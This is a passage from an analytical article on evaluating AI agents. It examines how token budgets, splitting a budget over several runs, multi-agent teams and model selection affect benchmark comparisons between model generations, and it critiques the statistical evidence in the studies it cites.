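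Each model attempted every task ten times. The agent learned whether each answer it submitted was correct in only half of the runs. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when the history grew too long, the harness summarised the old parts. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the upper end of what evaluators usually allow to the limit in this experiment.

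| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

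The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets less than doubled. The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no benefit. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent could not tell which one, so a user who needs a single final answer may gain less.

These are averages over six models, so they do not show whether newer models gained more. But McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models began to succeed at smaller budgets and, except on HealthBench, then improved faster as they used more tokens. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of the later models mostly kept rising.

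The evidence from levelling off is weaker than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as still rising if its growth over the last doubling of the token budget is equivalent to at least one point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points over the doubling. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks in this experiment, or 60 runs per model with each type of feedback, so one late success adds 1.7 points and is enough to count as growth. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, the oldest and newest Claude models were both still improving at the token limit, while the one between them had levelled off.

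Models can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, two of the five models stopped improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the attack. A straight line fitted to the gains of weak, middling and strong models might not show this pattern.

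McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on the five main benchmarks and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. They measured which tasks each model solved in at least two of its five runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and solved them more consistently on all except HealthBench. They also needed fewer tokens on four benchmarks.

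These results suggest that a fixed budget can distort a comparison of generations in either direction. The following numbers are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, 1 million tokens | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Hard tasks, 10 million tokens | 8% | 40% | 32 points |
| Easy tasks, 1 million tokens | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Easy tasks, 10 million tokens | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

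On the hard tasks, the small token budget hides most of the newer model's advantage, because only the newer model can make good use of the extra tokens in a larger budget. On the easy tasks, the small budget exaggerates the advantage, because the older model can solve many of the same tasks but needs more tokens to do so. Both patterns also hold in log-odds.

Testing models at different token budgets causes another error. Comparing an older model's score on the easy tasks at 1 million tokens with a newer model's at 10 million would show a 30-point improvement, although the models differ by only 5 points when both have 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of score against budget.

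An agent can also use a larger total budget for several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting a fixed budget over ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On average, estimated scores rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. The gain tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, with correlations between gain and release date from −0.33 to −0.73.

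On FrontierMath, splitting the budget lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A ceiling on scores could explain smaller gains, but not these losses. These models may need one long run to solve the hardest problems. However, twelve tasks are too few to establish that splitting the budget hurts them, and six models are few for a trend. If the order of the six gains were random, a correlation at least as strong as −0.73 would appear about 6% of the time.

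### One agent or several

A harness can also divide a task among several cooperating agents. If their main benefit is to catch mistakes or explore more options, a strong single agent may have less need of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. (One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.)

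Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents worked separately and a final step combined their output. In *centralised* teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In *decentralised* teams, the agents discussed the task among themselves. *Hybrid* teams had both a coordinator and discussion among the agents. All five setups had the same tools, and the single agent was given more steps so that its total budget matched that of a team.

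They conclude that additional agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent, ordered by the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
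| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |

Centralised teams gained an average of 7 points on the three benchmarks below the threshold and lost an average of 10 on the three above it. Without Finance-Agent, the gain below the threshold becomes a loss of about 3 points, and without PlanCraft, the loss above it shrinks to about 1 point. Above the threshold, the largest gain came from decentralised teams on Workbench, where the single agent was strongest.

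The type of task explains the results on Finance-Agent and PlanCraft better than the single agent's score does. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, such as news, company filings and operations, that agents can research at the same time. In PlanCraft, making an object may take only three steps, and each depends on the one before. In the logs, teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

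The statistical evidence for the threshold comes from a regression over all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of system. The regression estimates the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents at −0.236 (interval −0.396 to −0.076), so extra agents add less when the single agent does better.

That interval excludes zero, but the single agent's score is both the baseline for the teams and one of the results that the regression predicts, so chance can create the same pattern. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks for each combination on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Suppose two models would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run, alone or in a team. On 20 tasks, one might score 60% alone and the other 40%. If both teams then score 50%, the model that looked stronger seems to lose ten points from teamwork and the one that looked weaker seems to gain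 ten. Measuring the baseline on different tasks would remove this error.

The 45% threshold is less certain than the interaction. Kim and colleagues calculate it by dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents, 0.040, by 0.236, then converting the result back to a success rate. The interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The calculation also leaves out the terms for coordination costs, which change when a system adds agents. Including all nine interaction terms hardly improved predictions for combinations held out of the fit, raising the share of variance predicted from 0.358 to 0.373.

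A cleaner test would compare weak and strong models on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues give results by developer on Finance-Agent, where centralised teams raised success from 28.0% to 63.6% with Anthropic's models and from 46.5% to 79.0% with OpenAI's. Kim and colleagues state gains as percentages of the single agent's score, which makes Anthropic's gain (127%) look almost twice as large as OpenAI's (70%). In percentage points, the gains are 36 and 33, and in log-odds both are about 1.5. The apparent decline in the benefit from the weaker group to the stronger one thus comes almost entirely from the scale. (The team scores for the three developers average more than the 63.1% reported for all models, so Kim and colleagues may have calculated them differently.)

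Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks as the underlying models improve. The interaction with the single agent's score remained significant in the analysis of all six benchmarks. In a simpler analysis of four of the benchmarks, coordination overhead seemed to grow with the number of tools (−0.162), but the estimate shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant when all six were analyzed.

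### Choosing models for the test

The number of models limits what a test of capability can show, however many tasks each model attempts. The general-task runs in Harness-Bench provide only ten points for a correlation across models. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods, so ten models can amount to fewer than ten independent observations.

Capability should be measured separately from the effect being tested. Analysts can rank the models on half of the tasks and estimate the effect on the other half, so that luck on particular tasks doesn't influence both. But this would not solve the problem with Qwen in Harness-Bench, because Qwen would probably fail in Goose on both halves. Analysts can avoid that problem by ranking the models in a harness that is not part of the comparison, on different tasks of the same kind. The tasks used to estimate the effect should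 be ones where every model's score can rise or fall.

Even with a good measure of capability, stronger models tend to differ from weaker ones in other ways. A newer model is usually stronger, but its developer may also have trained it on more agent tasks, on runs from a particular harness or on material that includes the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models in their experiment may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems. If an effect differs between old and new models, the reason could be capability or any of these differences in training.

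Testing several generations from each developer, as McFadyen and colleagues did, shows whether a trend appears within developers or only between them, but it doesn't separate capability from release date. Testing large and small models that a developer released together, such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, keeps the date nearly fixed, although model size then changes with capability. It is also useful to compare an older large model with a newer small one that has similar scores. If the effect differs between those two, capability alone can't explain the difference.

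To test a claim about future models, analysts can fit the trend to only the older models and check how well it predicts the effect for the newest ones. In Hsu and Lu's experiment, the loss fell from 63 points for GPT-5.2 to 30 for GPT-5.4. A straight line through those two results would have predicted almost no loss for GPT-5.5 and a gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both lost about 11 points.
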